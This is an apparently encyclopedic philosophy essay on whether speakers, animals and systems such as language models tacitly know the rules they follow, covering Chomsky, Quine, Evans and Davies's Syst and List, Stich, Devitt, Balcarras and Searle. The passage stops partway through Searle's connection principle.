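# Having a rule or a capacity, and knowing that one has it

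## What it is to have a rule, to use it and to be aware of it

People follow many rules that they could not write down. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists disagree about whether people know these rules, and the disagreement also covers abilities, animals and computer programs. They disagree partly about what goes on inside people and machines, and partly about whether anything can know a rule, or know of a capacity, without being in some way aware of having it.

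A native speaker of English may accept "the child seems to be sleeping" and reject "the child seems sleeping" without being able to say why. Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues (2011), in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited*, point out that a speaker who would never use the second sentence can still know that it means that the child seems to be sleeping, not that the child seems sleepy. They argue that she cannot understand it just by correcting it into grammatical English, because "the child seems sleepy" is also grammatical and looks much like it. Pietroski (2014), in *Form and Composition*, lists this among many examples in which a string of words has a certain number of meanings and competent speakers cannot hear any others.

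Linguists can say roughly what the rule is. Brogaard (2013), in *It's Not What it Seems*, calls "seem" a subject-raising verb, which means that the noun before it belongs in meaning to the material after it. "The child seems to be sleeping" therefore amounts to "it seems that the child is sleeping". An adjective or an infinitive with "to" can directly follow "seems", but the "-ing" form of a verb cannot. The speaker is better at judging such sentences than at explaining her judgments. If asked to explain, she might guess that no word in "-ing" can come after "seems", but "the film seems interesting" is fine because "interesting" is an adjective there (one can say "very interesting" but not "very sleeping").

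Whether a speaker knows a rule and whether she knows that she knows it are separate questions, because the first concerns her knowledge of a fact about English and the second her knowledge of a fact about herself. A linguist could assure her that she has a rule for "seem" without telling her what it is. She would then have good reason to believe that she has the rule but still be unable to state it. A foreign student might be in the opposite position. He has memorised the rule from a textbook and knows that he knows it, but he still says "seems sleeping" whenever he talks fast.

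It also matters what kind of thing she might know. Stich (1971), in *What Every Speaker Knows*, distinguishes facts about particular sentences, the rules of the speaker's own language, and principles common to all human languages. An example of the first is the fact that "the child seems sleeping" is bad. Stich finds it most plausible that speakers know facts of this kind, although he ends by denying that they know any of the three. One could accept that she knows the sentence is bad and still doubt that she knows the rule that makes it bad.

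### Five relations to a rule

"Having a rule" can mean any of the following.

1. Conforming to it: her behaviour fits the rule, whatever produces the behaviour.
2. Being guided by it: an inner state of hers carries the rule and helps to cause the behaviour.
3. Being able to state it or use it elsewhere: she can put the rule into words, or bring it to bear on tasks other than the one it normally governs.
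4. Representing it as her own: she takes it to be a rule that she herself goes by. This is self-attribution.
5. Knowing that she knows it. This is second-order knowledge, as opposed to first-order knowledge of the rule itself.

Conforming to a rule requires very little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements fit complicated equations that she doesn't need to know to keep her balance. Many different rules will also fit the same behaviour. The speaker's use of "seem" fits the rule about adjectives and infinitives, but it would equally fit an enormous list of permitted word pairs that agreed with that rule. So we can't tell which rule, if any, she has just from the fact that she conforms.

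A speaker can also have a rule without always following it. Chomsky (1965) holds that speakers know the grammar of their language, but distinguishes this knowledge from its use in actual speech, where memory limits, distraction and errors interfere. A tired speaker who says "seems sleeping" by mistake has not thereby lost the rule.

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished fitting a rule from being guided by one. He treated guidance as causal, and held that a rule guides a person only if she knows it and can state it. The word "guidance" can also be used more broadly, leaving that requirement open to argument. In this broader sense, an inner state can guide a person even if she could never state the rule.

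One way to find out whether a rule guides behaviour in this wider sense is to look at unusual cases. Berwick and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dyer and Dickinson let novice honeybees forage only on a few sunny late afternoons. On their first heavily overcast morning, the bees still found the food. Back in the hive, their dances correctly directed the others to fly away from the sun, which none of them could see, though on every earlier flight the food had lain towards it. The rule "fly towards the sun" could explain the afternoon flights, but not the morning dances. The dances make it much more likely that the bees represent something like the sun's whole daily course, but they don't show whether a bee is aware of it.

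Speakers give similar evidence. They understand "Was the hiker who lost kept walking in circles?" as asking whether the hiker who lost was kept walking in circles. It would make more sense to ask whether the hiker who was lost kept walking in circles, since hikers do get lost. What speakers know about hikers would have led them to the second reading, so something else must produce the first.

Philosophers use the term *tacit knowledge* for an inner state that embodies a rule and explains behaviour even though its owner cannot state the rule. They disagree about whether tacit knowledge, despite its name, is a kind of knowledge or only resembles it.

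*Explicit knowledge*, by contrast, is knowledge that a person can state when suitably asked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ruth, an English speaker who knows that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois and will say so if asked. Stich lists the usual marks of such knowledge: the person has at some time thought of or been aware of the fact, she will assert it if she is honest and psychologically normal, and at the very least she can understand a sentence that expresses it. The speaker with the rule for "seem" may have none of these marks and may even lack the concept of an infinitive.

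Reasoning with a rule is a different ability from stating it, though the two usually go together. Ruth can combine what she knows about Chicago with her other beliefs and conclude, for example, that a friend who has moved to the largest city in Illinois now lives by a lake. The speaker appears unable to use the rule for "seem" in this way, whether to write an exercise for foreign students or to work out how English differs from another language. The philosopher Martin Davies counts this isolation from inference among the marks of tacit knowledge, along with being inaccessible to consciousness and involving concepts that the knower has only tacitly. A student who recites a rule by rote, by contrast, can state it but cannot use it.

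Self-attribution, unlike conforming to a rule or being guided by one, can be mistaken. Many people sincerely believe that they never end a sentence with a preposition, but often do, so the rule they attribute to themselves is not the one that guides them. A correct self-attribution can come about in different ways. Our speaker might study recordings of her own talk, as a linguist would study a stranger's, and infer that she has the rule. Or she might read the rule in a grammar book and feel at once that she has been following it all along. Either way, she would now represent the rule as hers. To know that she knows it, she would have to be right about herself, have good grounds for thinking so, and really know the rule.

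### Capacities and know-how

The same distinctions apply to a capacity such as swimming. A floating log and a swimmer both conform to the laws of buoyancy, but only the swimmer has trained control over her limbs that produces the strokes. She may be unable to explain the stroke to a beginner or adapt it to a strong current, and she may not think of herself as someone who can swim. A woman who learned as a small child and has since forgotten the lessons could have the capacity without knowing it until she fell off a boat and found herself swimming. Someone can also be quite sure that he can swim when he cannot.

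Philosophers call what the swimmer has *know-how*, knowing how to do something, and distinguish it from *knowledge-that*, knowing that something is so. A swimmer with her arm in plaster presumably still knows how to swim although she cannot do it at present, so know-how and ability are not quite the same. Writers also disagree about how far know-how consists of knowledge-that. The distinction still matters for the speaker, because hardly anyone denies that she knows how to speak English. Stich grants this on his first page, but he disputes that she has knowledge-that about English grammar. The second-order question about swimming also concerns knowledge-that, since the woman on the boat lacked the knowledge that she could swim.

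Knowledge-that usually involves belief. To believe something is to take it to be so, in a way that helps explain what one does, together with one's other beliefs and desires. Knowledge requires more than true belief, since a lucky guess can be true. It is usually taken to require *justification* as well, which means good grounds or a reliable source, though most philosophers think that even a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge in odd cases. Knowledge is also *factive*, meaning that only truths can be known. If "seem" does not work as the grammar book describes, then nobody knew that it did, however good their reasons were. Logicians also call a machine factive when every sentence on its list of known sentences is true.

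### Three things called self-awareness

Writers use "self-awareness" for at least three things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

Self-awareness in the weakest sense means representing one's own states. A phone that displays its battery level does this, because one part of it carries information about another, but nobody supposes that the phone has an idea of itself.

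Thinking of one's states in the first person is more demanding. Suppose the speaker hears an old recording of herself, does not recognise her voice, and remarks that the woman on the tape always puts "to be" after "seems". Her thought is true and is about her own habit, but she would not express it by saying "I". When she recognises the voice, she comes to think of the habit as hers, though the habit itself has not changed.

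The third thing is *phenomenal consciousness*. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, as when one has a toothache or smells coffee. The speaker has such an experience when she hears "the child seems sleeping" and the sentence grates on her. The experience need not involve any thought about herself, and it does not make her aware of the rule.

Phenomenal consciousness is defined differently from *access consciousness*, a term introduced by the philosopher Ned Block. A content is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. The speaker's verdict is access conscious because she can say that the sentence is wrong, correct a child who says it, and wonder why it is wrong. The rule behind the verdict seems to be available for none of these purposes. Whether access and experience can occur without each other is disputed,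 but a claim about one is not by itself a claim about the other.

These distinctions also apply to language models. A language model is a large network of simple calculations that training has adjusted to predict the next piece of a text, which also lets it write text. Its *weights* are the numbers that training sets, which ordinarily stay the same between conversations, while its *activations* are the numbers it computes as it processes a particular text. A model may always use "seem" correctly and may also write a paragraph about subject-raising verbs when asked, but that doesn't show that the paragraph has anything to do with whatever produces the correct usage.

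### Where the positions part

The oldest disagreement is over whether the speaker, who has the rule without being aware of it, knows it. Hornstein (1998), in *Noam Chomsky*, reports that Chomsky is puzzled that anyone would require rules to be accessible to consciousness before granting that people follow them. Chomsky asks what more one could want from a theory that perfectly described how sound waves reaching the ear lead to understanding, so far as the language faculty is involved. Those who want more tend to start from cases like Ruth's and ask what "know" still means when the ordinary signs of knowledge are absent. They can also appeal to simplicity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, without some argument for crediting the speaker with knowledge, it seems simplest to say that the rules accurately describe her speech, as the equations describe the cyclist.

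Someone who thinks that awareness does matter still has to say what kind. Access may be enough, in which case the rule must be available to the speaker for reasoning and report, but she need not think about herself at all. Or she may also have to represent the rule, or her grasp of it, as her own. A still stronger demand is what philosophers call the *KK principle*, that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. If the principle holds, the two questions about the speaker are less independent than they look, because if she doesn't know that she knows the rule, she doesn't know the rule.

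Understanding raises a similar problem. The speaker understands the sentence about the child, and a program might handle the same sentence without a mistake. People disagree about whether the program would also understand it and, if not, whether it lacks awareness or something else.

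## The case that a system can know its rules without awareness

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky claimed that every speaker of a language has internalised a grammar, a finite system of rules that determines which strings of words are sentences and what structure each has. He added that a speaker may be unaware of the rules, may even be unable to become aware of them, and may be wrong in what she says about her own knowledge of the language. On this view, a speaker who rejects "the child seems sleeping" has a rule for "seem" that she may never have been able to bring to mind.

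Chomsky argues that an internal grammar best explains what a speaker of English can do. She understands sentences that nobody has uttered before, and there is no longest sentence, because one can always add another clause. Her finite brain cannot store them all, so something finite in her must fix the structure and meaning of an unlimited number of sentences. A grammar is a hypothesis about what that something is. Her conscious beliefs about English are too few, and too often false, to explain this ability. Biologists inferred genes from their effects in much the same way, and it would be odd to require that people be able to notice their inner grammar but not their genes.

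Some accounts of how children learn language suggest that learners need knowledge of grammar too. On these accounts, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, an infant is like a linguist among people whose language she does not know. The infant unconsciously forms hypotheses about words and constructions, tests them against what he hears and revises them. He could not form a hypothesis about noun phrases without the concept of a noun phrase. Even if this is right, it is little evidence about adults, because speakers might discard this knowledge once they have learned the language.

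Jerry Fodor extended the explanatory argument beyond language in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968). Most adults can tie their shoes but would struggle to explain how. Fodor thought that psychologists could explain the skill by a sequence of simple operations, which he illustrated with an imaginary little man in the head who follows written instructions for tying shoes. He argued that if someone knows how to do something but can't explain how she does it, and an optimal simulation of her would do it by running through a certain sequence of operations, then she tacitly knows that sequence.

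Much depends on what "optimal" means here. Two robots might tie identical bows by different steps, and both would simulate her perfectly if the finished bows were all that mattered.

### Quine's challenge

Two grammars can have different rules and still generate exactly the same sentences. One might build "the old dog" by joining "old" to "dog" and then adding "the", while the other joins "the" to "old" and then adds "dog". Everything a speaker accepts or rejects could fit both, and a linguist can't ask her which rules she uses, because by hypothesis she can't state them. Quine asked what it could mean, then, to say that one grammar guides her and the other merely fits. For an answer, he required that the difference show up in her dispositions to behave, and that these involve more than accepting some strings and rejecting others.

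The same problem arises for meaning. Some philosophers describe a speaker's grasp of meaning by a theory with axioms for words, from which statements about the meanings of whole sentences follow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that different sets of axioms can yield the same statements, which raises the question of which set the speaker knows. A familiar argument for crediting speakers with knowledge of their language doesn't answer it. Ernest LePore imagines that Cinderella starts to run when Arabella shouts "It's almost midnight!" To explain her running, we have to suppose, among other things, that she believes the sentence means that it is almost midnight. That is a good reason to credit her with this belief, but any set of axioms that gives the sentence this meaning would explain her running equally well.

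### Syst and List

Gareth Evans proposed an answer in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), and Martin Davies developed it. Evans imagined a language of a hundred sentences, each made of one of ten names and one of ten predicates. One theory of this language has a hundred axioms, one for the meaning of each sentence. Another has an axiom for each of the twenty words and one more for combining them. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning. But someone who understands the sentences word by word has, for each name, an inner state that helps her understand all ten sentences containing it, whereas someone who learned the hundred sentences as wholes has no such state.

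Davies's encyclopedia article *Knowledge (Explicit, Implicit and Tacit)* (2015) compares two systems that pronounce three-letter strings. Each position has five possible letters, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 strings. Fifteen rules, one for each letter in each position, determine how they are all pronounced. For example, the strings might begin with b, d, m, p or t, have any of the five vowels in the middle, and end with b, d, g, n or p. The rule for an initial "b" would then apply to 25 strings, since any of five vowels and five final letters can follow it. One system, which Davies calls Syst, works out each pronunciation from the three rules that apply. The other, List, stores 125 separate facts about how the strings sound. Both give the same pronunciation for every string.

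Now suppose each system loses one stored item. If Syst loses its rule for an initial "b", it goes wrong on all 25 strings that begin with "b" and on no others. If List loses its entry for "bad", it goes wrong only on "bad". List could also fail on exactly those 25 strings, but only if it happened to lose each of their 25 entries separately.

The two systems also differ in how they change. A southern English speaker who settles in Leeds may start to pronounce the "u" in "tub" with the vowel of "put". If she reads as Syst does, changing her one rule for "u" changes how she pronounces 25 strings, including "bud", "mug" and "pun", which she may not have heard anyone in Leeds say. If she reads as List does, "tub" changes and the others stay the same until she relearns them. A change that spreads to other words is evidence of a rule only if it spreads without her reasoning about it, because a person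 with a list might notice the pattern, infer that the other words probably work alike, and correct them one at a time.

How a system learns is another clue to whether it has rules or only a list. Together, the strings "bad", "deg", "min", "pop" and "tub" contain every letter permitted in each position. A learner who could tell which sound goes with which letter could pick up all fifteen rules from these five strings and read the other 120 unaided. Nobody could work out the other 120 entries on a list from these five without finding the rules.

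These are the kind of dispositions Quine asked for. They can also distinguish sets of rules that are more alike than Syst's and List's. A reader might use thirty rules, five for the first letters and twenty-five for the endings. She would pronounce all 125 strings correctly, but if she lost her rule for "-ad" she would mispronounce "bad", "dad", "mad", "pad" and "tad" and still pronounce "bag" correctly. Syst has no single rule whose loss would cause just those errors.

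*Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (Heal 1994) states the general condition for tacit knowledge of a theory. A person has such knowledge if, for each proposition in the theory, a separate element inside her causally links her explicit premises to her explicit conclusions, and if the pattern of causes matches the logical pattern of the theory. The condition does not require her to be aware of the theory. A short computer program could have the structure of Syst, and hardly anyone would think the program was aware of its rules.

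### Tables and trained networks

A spreadsheet with 125 rows, each pairing a string with its pronunciation, is List. But some lookup tables pass the test. A program that looks up each letter in one of three five-row tables and joins the results is Syst, although it only looks things up. Passing depends on whether one stored item serves many cases, and on which cases it serves. Davies (1990) calls a process *causally systematic* relative to a pattern in its inputs and outputs if a single mechanism helps to produce every output that fits the pattern.

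Trained networks are harder to classify. Davies also required the relevant inputs to share some physical property that makes the mechanism respond. For example, every string beginning with "b" might press the same switch. But networks often spread their representation of a word over many units, in a pattern that varies with the context. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives the example of a network that may represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee share no single pattern, they may not all engage the same mechanism. Davies concluded that such networks do not have tacit knowledge.

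Suppose someone trains a network on 100 of the 125 strings and it then pronounces the remaining 25 correctly, which List could not do. Damage to any small part of the network might still make many pronunciations slightly worse, without picking out the strings that share a letter. If we applied the test strictly, we would then have to class the network with List. It seems better to say that the network follows the fifteen rules approximately, and to accept that tacit knowledge can come in degrees.

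Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge after all. The models convert each word into a long series of numbers, an *embedding*, and words with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. In her view, tacit knowledge does not require the inputs to share an identical property, as long as they are close enough together for the network to process them in the same way. Her main evidence is an experiment in which Meng and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They disrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them bit by bit and found that activations in certain middle layers were important for bringing the answer back. They then altered weights in those layers so that the model would place the tower in another city. After an edit that placed it in Berlin, the model wrote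 that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower. Such edits also changed its answers to other wordings of the question.

A network that had memorised each wording separately would have changed its answer only to the wording that the researchers edited. So the model behaved like Syst, but only across different wordings of one fact. It may still store each landmark's location separately, as List does with pronunciations, and there is hardly a rule it could use instead, since landmarks' names seldom reveal where they are. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model stores a fact than that it has a rule covering many facts, as a rule of grammar does. Budding herself calls the evidence preliminary.

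### Why some rules must work unconsidered

An older argument, which does not depend on any test for tacit knowledge, aims to show that nobody could follow rules if they always had to consider them first. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he does not yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise still does not draw the conclusion, and asks for another premise, that if all three are true then so is the conclusion. However many premises Achilles adds, the Tortoise never draws the conclusion. Inferring something means following a rule, which is different from accepting the rule as another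 premise.

Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the idea that to act intelligently one must first consider a rule and then apply it. One can also consider a rule intelligently or stupidly. If considering it intelligently required an earlier act of considering, and that act required another, nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

A reader who consciously consults the rule for an initial "b" has to see that "bad" falls under it. If she needed a second rule to tell her which strings begin with "b", she would have to see that this rule applied too, and so on. Writing the rules inside her head would not help unless something there could carry them out without looking up how. Computers avoid the problem because their circuits respond to some instructions directly. Fodor's little man, who looks up instructions in books, also needs to be able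 to do a few things without looking them up.

The argument proves that applying a rule can't always depend on first considering another one. Since people do apply rules, they must apply some without considering them first. The argument doesn't establish that the rules of grammar are among these, because speakers might rely on mechanisms that correspond to no grammar. It also doesn't show that people can't be aware of the rules they apply this way. A chess player doesn't usually think about how bishops move before she moves one, but she could explain it if someone asked. The regress stops as soon as she acts without consulting the rule, whether or not she could have consulted it. One can therefore accept the argument and still require that people be able to state the rules they know. Ryle himself thought that know-how comes first and that people can do many things skilfully without following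 hidden instructions, and he did not conclude that people have tacit knowledge of rules.

### Competence without represented rules

Michael Devitt defends a related view of language in *Ignorance of Language* (2006). He accepts that speakers are competent and that linguists' grammars are largely true, but he sees no good reason to think speakers represent the rules of those grammars. In his view, a grammar describes the sentences speakers produce, and how speakers produce them is a further question. He compares speakers to a machine that prints well-formed formulas of logic. A logician can define these formulas with a few rules, and everything the machine prints must conform to them. But the machine may work by quite different rules and contain no representation of the logician's.

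If Devitt is right, Chomsky concludes too much. Something finite in the speaker explains her grasp of new sentences, but it might be a skill that respects the grammar without representing it.

A defender of tacit knowledge can reply that Evans and Davies never required a written rule. Syst might hold its rule for "b" as a line of text or just as a wire from a switch to a buzzer, and forgetting and revising could follow the same pattern in either case. Devitt allows that speakers may embody some rules without representing them, so he need not object to the wire. The remaining dispute is whether the rules speakers embody are the ones in the linguist's grammar, which looks like an empirical question. Devitt's view would be harder to hold if brain damage regularly took away together just those constructions that a grammar derives from one rule. It would gain support if speakers lost constructions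 one at a time, or in groups that no grammar predicts. A similar question arises in artificial grammar experiments, where people learn to sort strings of letters by a pattern they cannot state and may be using either rules or remembered fragments.

### Too many grammars

Devitt doubts that speakers represent a grammar at all. In *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*, Balcarras (2023) argues that if having a grammar is a matter of how one's inner states function, then speakers have far too many grammars.

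Suppose, to simplify, that a speaker has a grammar if some neural relation to it makes her, other things being equal, interpret each sentence she hears according to that grammar. Let G be the correct grammar of her language. Let B be a "bent" grammar that matches G for every expression of fewer than 100,000 words but gives every longer definite description the same meaning as "the cat". ("The old dog" is a definite description, and it can be lengthened by adding nouns and adjectives.) She will never take in a description that long, so everything she does fits B as well as it fits G.

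This is Quine's problem again, but Balcarras applies it to inner states as well as behaviour. Let N(s, G) mean that the speaker s stands in the relevant neural relation to the grammar G. Let *f* be a one-to-one pairing of grammars with others that agree with them about all expressions of usable length, where *f*(B) = G. Now define N\*(s, X) as holding exactly when N(s, *f*(X)) holds. Then N\*(s, B) holds exactly when N(s, G) does. The two formulas therefore describe the same condition of her brain, and whatever depends on one depends on the other. If N plays the role that the theory requires with respect to G, then N\* plays it with respect to B, so she has both grammars.

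One might object that she would not take a description of 100,001 words to mean "the cat", even if she could finish it. Balcarras replies that she would not understand a noun of 300 trillion words the way G specifies either. Linguists excuse such failures because their generalisations hold only when other things are equal, and he thinks the same excuse applies to B.

Evans and Davies seem to have a better answer, but Balcarras argues that it isn't enough. B has a special rule for long descriptions and G does not, so a brain whose causal structure matches G's should lack a part that B requires. Balcarras imagines a speaker, Floyd, in whose language descriptions of 100,000 words or more really do mean the same as "the cat". Floyd's brain has a part that corresponds to this rule, although it is never used. A rival grammar on which these descriptions all mean the same as "the mouse" has the same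 structure, so Floyd's brain matches both.

Christopher Peacocke's version of the account is stricter, requiring an inner state that can move Floyd from registering that something is a long description to registering that it means the cat. This seems to rule out the mouse, but Balcarras asks what kind of state registering is. It can't be ordinary belief, because a student who learns the axioms of her own phonology in a class does not come to believe everything that follows from them. If the theory instead defines these states by their function, as it defines having a grammar, then one can reinterpret them along with the grammar, and the theory no longer rules out the mouse.

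Balcarras argues that a speaker may not have the simplest of the fitting grammars, because her brain might use another. Every grammar of the minimalist type, which many followers of Chomsky favour, has an equivalent of another type whose set of rules can be exponentially larger. Neuroscientists could conceivably find that a speaker's brain uses the larger set.

The argument leaves Syst and List largely unaffected. Reinterpreting inner states does not change their causes and effects, so Syst still has fifteen parts that serve 25 strings each, and List still has no such parts. What counts as a letter or a sound also does not depend on any theory about what happens between them, and no string is too long to test. Grammars are more vulnerable to the argument because they assign meanings to expressions that nobody will ever use. Forgetting and revising can rule out many candidates for a speaker's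 grammar, but if Balcarras is right, they will never leave exactly one. He concludes that either having a grammar does not settle what a speaker's words mean, or it is not a functional state. He prefers the first option, though he does not claim to have shown that it is right.

### Knowledge or stored information

There is some reason to say that a speaker knows the rules if she has states with the right structure, though this is not obvious. The states carry information, come from her experience of the language, and explain why she gets new sentences right. We can't say as much about the cyclist and her equations, because nothing in the cyclist need correspond to the separate parts of the equations.

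Heal describes a case that suggests this definition of tacit knowledge is too broad. A woman can briefly disconnect her own heart, feed it pretend inputs and observe what it does, all without being aware of it. When she wonders about a man who has just climbed three flights of stairs, the answer that his heart will speed up to 120 beats a minute simply comes to mind. Her answers depend on the size, layout and muscle of her heart, as they might depend on the axioms of a theory. If illness altered one of these features, a group of answers would change and the others would stay the same. She therefore meets the condition for tacit knowledge, and Heal accepts that by this definition she has a tacit theory of the heart. Most people would probably say only that she has a heart and knows how to use it to get answers.

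Heal credits Peacocke with noticing two ways in which this theory differs from the usual examples. The woman does not seem able to forget part of it, and it seems bound to be true, at least if other people's hearts are like hers. Grammar may share the second feature. If a speaker's grammar fixes what her words mean, as Chomsky holds, it cannot be false of her own language. The reader who moved to Leeds, by contrast, could be wrong about "tub", because people there pronounce it a certain way whatever her rule is. The speaker's grammar would meet the requirement that knowledge be true, but only trivially, because it would itself determine the facts.

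It is harder to say that the speaker believes the rule, since she may lack the concepts in it and seems unable to reason with it. Budding uses the term "tacit knowledge" because Davies and AI researchers do, but leaves open whether it is knowledge in any stronger sense. Stich distinguishes beliefs from subdoxastic states, which help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves. On his distinction, the rules would be subdoxastic states.

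"Stored information" is too weak a term, however, because List also stores information, and more items of it than Syst does. Unlike List, Syst has a single item for each rule, which it uses wherever the rule applies. The tests of forgetting and revising can establish this about a person or a program without showing that either has beliefs or good grounds for them. Chomsky later offered "cognize" to anyone who would not say "know". The choice of word probably matters little for explaining speech, since the rules would play the same role in the explanation under either name.

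## The case that a rule beyond awareness is not known

Syst, the system that pronounces strings by fifteen rules, passes the tests for tacit knowledge that Evans and Davies devised, but many people would hesitate to say that it knows anything about the letter "b". They might object that its rule for "b" is inaccessible to consciousness, as the rule for "seem" is for a speaker who rejects "the child seems sleeping". Or they might object that the rule does not serve as a standard of correctness for Syst. If a loose wire makes Syst pronounce "b" as "p", its operation changes, but nothing in it registers the change as a mistake.

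Being conscious of a rule is different from treating it as a standard. The two are easy to confuse because someone who can recite a rule and checks her work against it does both. But a scholar of Old English can be fully conscious of one of its rules and never hold her own speech to it. And a speaker who hears herself say "seems sleeping" may wince and start the sentence again, treating something as a standard although she couldn't state the rule she broke.

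### Two marks of belief

Knowing that something is true usually involves believing it, so if the speaker doesn't believe the rule for "seem", she probably doesn't know it. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argues that such rules are not beliefs. He starts from three examples of inner states that help to produce beliefs.

The first is grammar. People with no training can sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones after only a few examples. They find themselves believing that a sentence is bad. If stored information about English produces that belief, they can't report what that information is.

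In a second example, from vision, Bela Julesz showed each eye a separate copy of a pattern of black and white dots, scattered at random over a grid of 100 by 100 cells. When the copies matched, people saw no depth. When he shifted a section of one copy towards the nose, that section seemed to stand in front of the rest, and when he shifted it towards the ear, it seemed to stand behind. Something in the viewers must have registered the mismatch between the two eyes, since there was no other clue to depth, but the viewers could report only that some dots looked nearer.

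E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one with her pupils enlarged. The men regularly found her more attractive in that one, but they generally couldn't point to any difference between the photographs.

Stich thinks most of us would deny that these people have beliefs about rules of grammar, pupils or mismatches between the eyes, and he traces this to two marks of belief. One is that we have conscious access to what we believe. A normal adult who believes that Chicago is in Illinois will say so if asked, and if she is paralysed or wants to lie, the thought will still come to her. This takes very little self-awareness, since toddlers can agree that something is so when they believe it, even though they often can't answer "Do you believe that?"

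Psychoanalysts credit their patients with beliefs that the patients can't bring to mind. Stich allows for such beliefs by granting that some mechanism may block a belief from becoming conscious as it normally would. He is much more reluctant to accept beliefs that by nature can't become conscious.

The pupils are a harder case, because some of the men might have noticed them if Hess had asked. Stich suggests that the question would have led them to form a new belief, whereas asking a man his mother's maiden name brings back a belief he already had. To support this, Stich needs his other mark of belief, inferential integration, which means that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. A man who believed that both the pupils and the earlobes were larger in one photograph could conclude that several of the girl's features were larger. One of Hess's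 subjects who noticed only enlarged earlobes would probably not conclude this, although something in him had registered the pupils.

Suppose a linguist believes that if English has a certain rule, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believes that English has the rule, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if she has no view about the rule, she won't draw that conclusion, even though her own language system has used the rule since childhood. If her research later convinces her that English has the rule, she will have two states with the same content. She can reason with the new one, while the old one goes on helping her to understand sentences as before.

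Gilbert Harman had counted many more states as beliefs. He held that people infer how far away things are from cues such as overlapping surfaces, that this inference starts from the stimulation of the retina, and that whatever serves as a premise in an inference is, to that extent, a belief. Stich accepts that perception may well involve something like inference, but concludes that states other than beliefs can take part in it. If we called them all beliefs, we would need a new word for the ones people can report and reason with freely. Harman also had trouble saying what the stimulation of a retina is a belief about, since most perceivers know nothing about their retinas and so can't believe that their retinas are being stimulated in a certain way.

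Stich's marks come in degrees. A student may use a law of physics in every exam and never think of it on an icy road. Stich also can't explain why the two marks usually go together, though he suspects it is not a coincidence. But the rule for "seem" lacks both marks so clearly that the existence of borderline cases hardly affects how we should classify it.

### What speakers know, and what they cognize

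*What Every Speaker Knows*, which Stich published seven years earlier, argues more simply that talk of knowledge adds nothing. A theory of projectiles describes how a cannonball will fly, given its starting speed and angle, but nobody credits the cannonball with tacit knowledge of the theory. Stich thought it just as pointless to credit a child with knowledge of the principles common to all languages, and he took much the same view of speakers and the rules of their grammar. The comparison is inexact because, on Evans and Davies's account, a speaker may have a separate inner state for each rule, while a cannonball does not. But Stich could accept this and still deny that such states are knowledge.

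Thomas Nagel had suggested that if someone comes to recognise a fact about himself "from the inside", without relying on watching his own behaviour, this is a reason to say that he knew it unconsciously. A patient in analysis may recognise in this way that he has resented his brother for years. Nagel thought that speakers have the same experience when they read an accurate statement of a grammatical rule. Stich denied this. Linguists who study the rules of a modern grammar have to deduce what follows from them and compare the results with their own judgments, one sentence at a time. Nagel's claim is more plausible for simple rules such as the one for "seem", but a reader who feels that she has always followed such a rule may only have run through a few examples very quickly.

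Stich also denied that being a competent speaker involves knowing which sentences are grammatical. He compared the speaker to a Bedouin who knows the way from an oasis to a village and always turns 30 degrees north by northwest at a certain dry riverbed. If the Bedouin has never heard of degrees or compass points, it seems wrong to say he knows that he must turn 30 degrees. But he does know that he must turn *this* way, as he could show by turning. Similarly, a speaker without the concept of grammaticality may know only that one sentence is like certain others.

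Stich argues that the speaker learns even this when she hears the sentence, much as one learns how a drink tastes by tasting it. As a child she acquired only a capacity to gain such knowledge. His evidence is that it makes sense to ask people to justify beliefs they have held for years, but the speaker has nothing to offer in support of her verdict. The sentence just sounds wrong to her, as a patch of colour just looks yellow. Stich admits that his conviction goes well beyond his arguments, and this evidence is not strong. Many people believe that Ulan Bator is the capital of Mongolia but could offer little support except that they must have read it somewhere. Still, his view explains how a speaker can have a verdict on a sentence that nobody has uttered before, without supposing that she has held a belief about it since childhood.

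Chomsky offered critics of this kind the term "cognize" in *Rules and Representations* (1980). He proposed that speakers cognize the facts they know about their language, the rules behind those facts, and the innate principles behind the rules. Cognizing has the structure and character of knowing but need not be accessible to consciousness. Chomsky added that if a speaker miraculously became conscious of the rules she cognizes, nobody would hesitate to say that she knew them.

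Even if "cognize" can replace "know" in an explanation of speech, it fits other uses of "know" less well. If someone knows that the last bus leaves at ten, others can learn it from her and ask her how she knows, and she can plan her evening around it. A speaker who merely cognizes the rule for "seem" can't tell anyone what the rule is or plan anything around it. Since "cognize" covers both such rules and the facts that speakers can report, anyone who used only that word would soon need another way to mark Stich's boundary.

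### Searle's connection principle

In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, Searle (1990) makes the stronger claim that a rule which could never become conscious is not a mental state at all, so the speaker has no such rule to believe, know or cognize. According to his *connection principle*, every unconscious state with real *intentionality* (the way a thought or a desire is about something) must be accessible in principle to consciousness.

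1. A thirsty man's desire is really about water. When we call a dry lawn thirsty, we only talk as if it had a desire.
2. Whatever is really about something presents it under some aspect. The man may want water without wanting H₂O, if he has never heard of H₂O, although these are the same stuff. Searle calls this *aspectual shape*.
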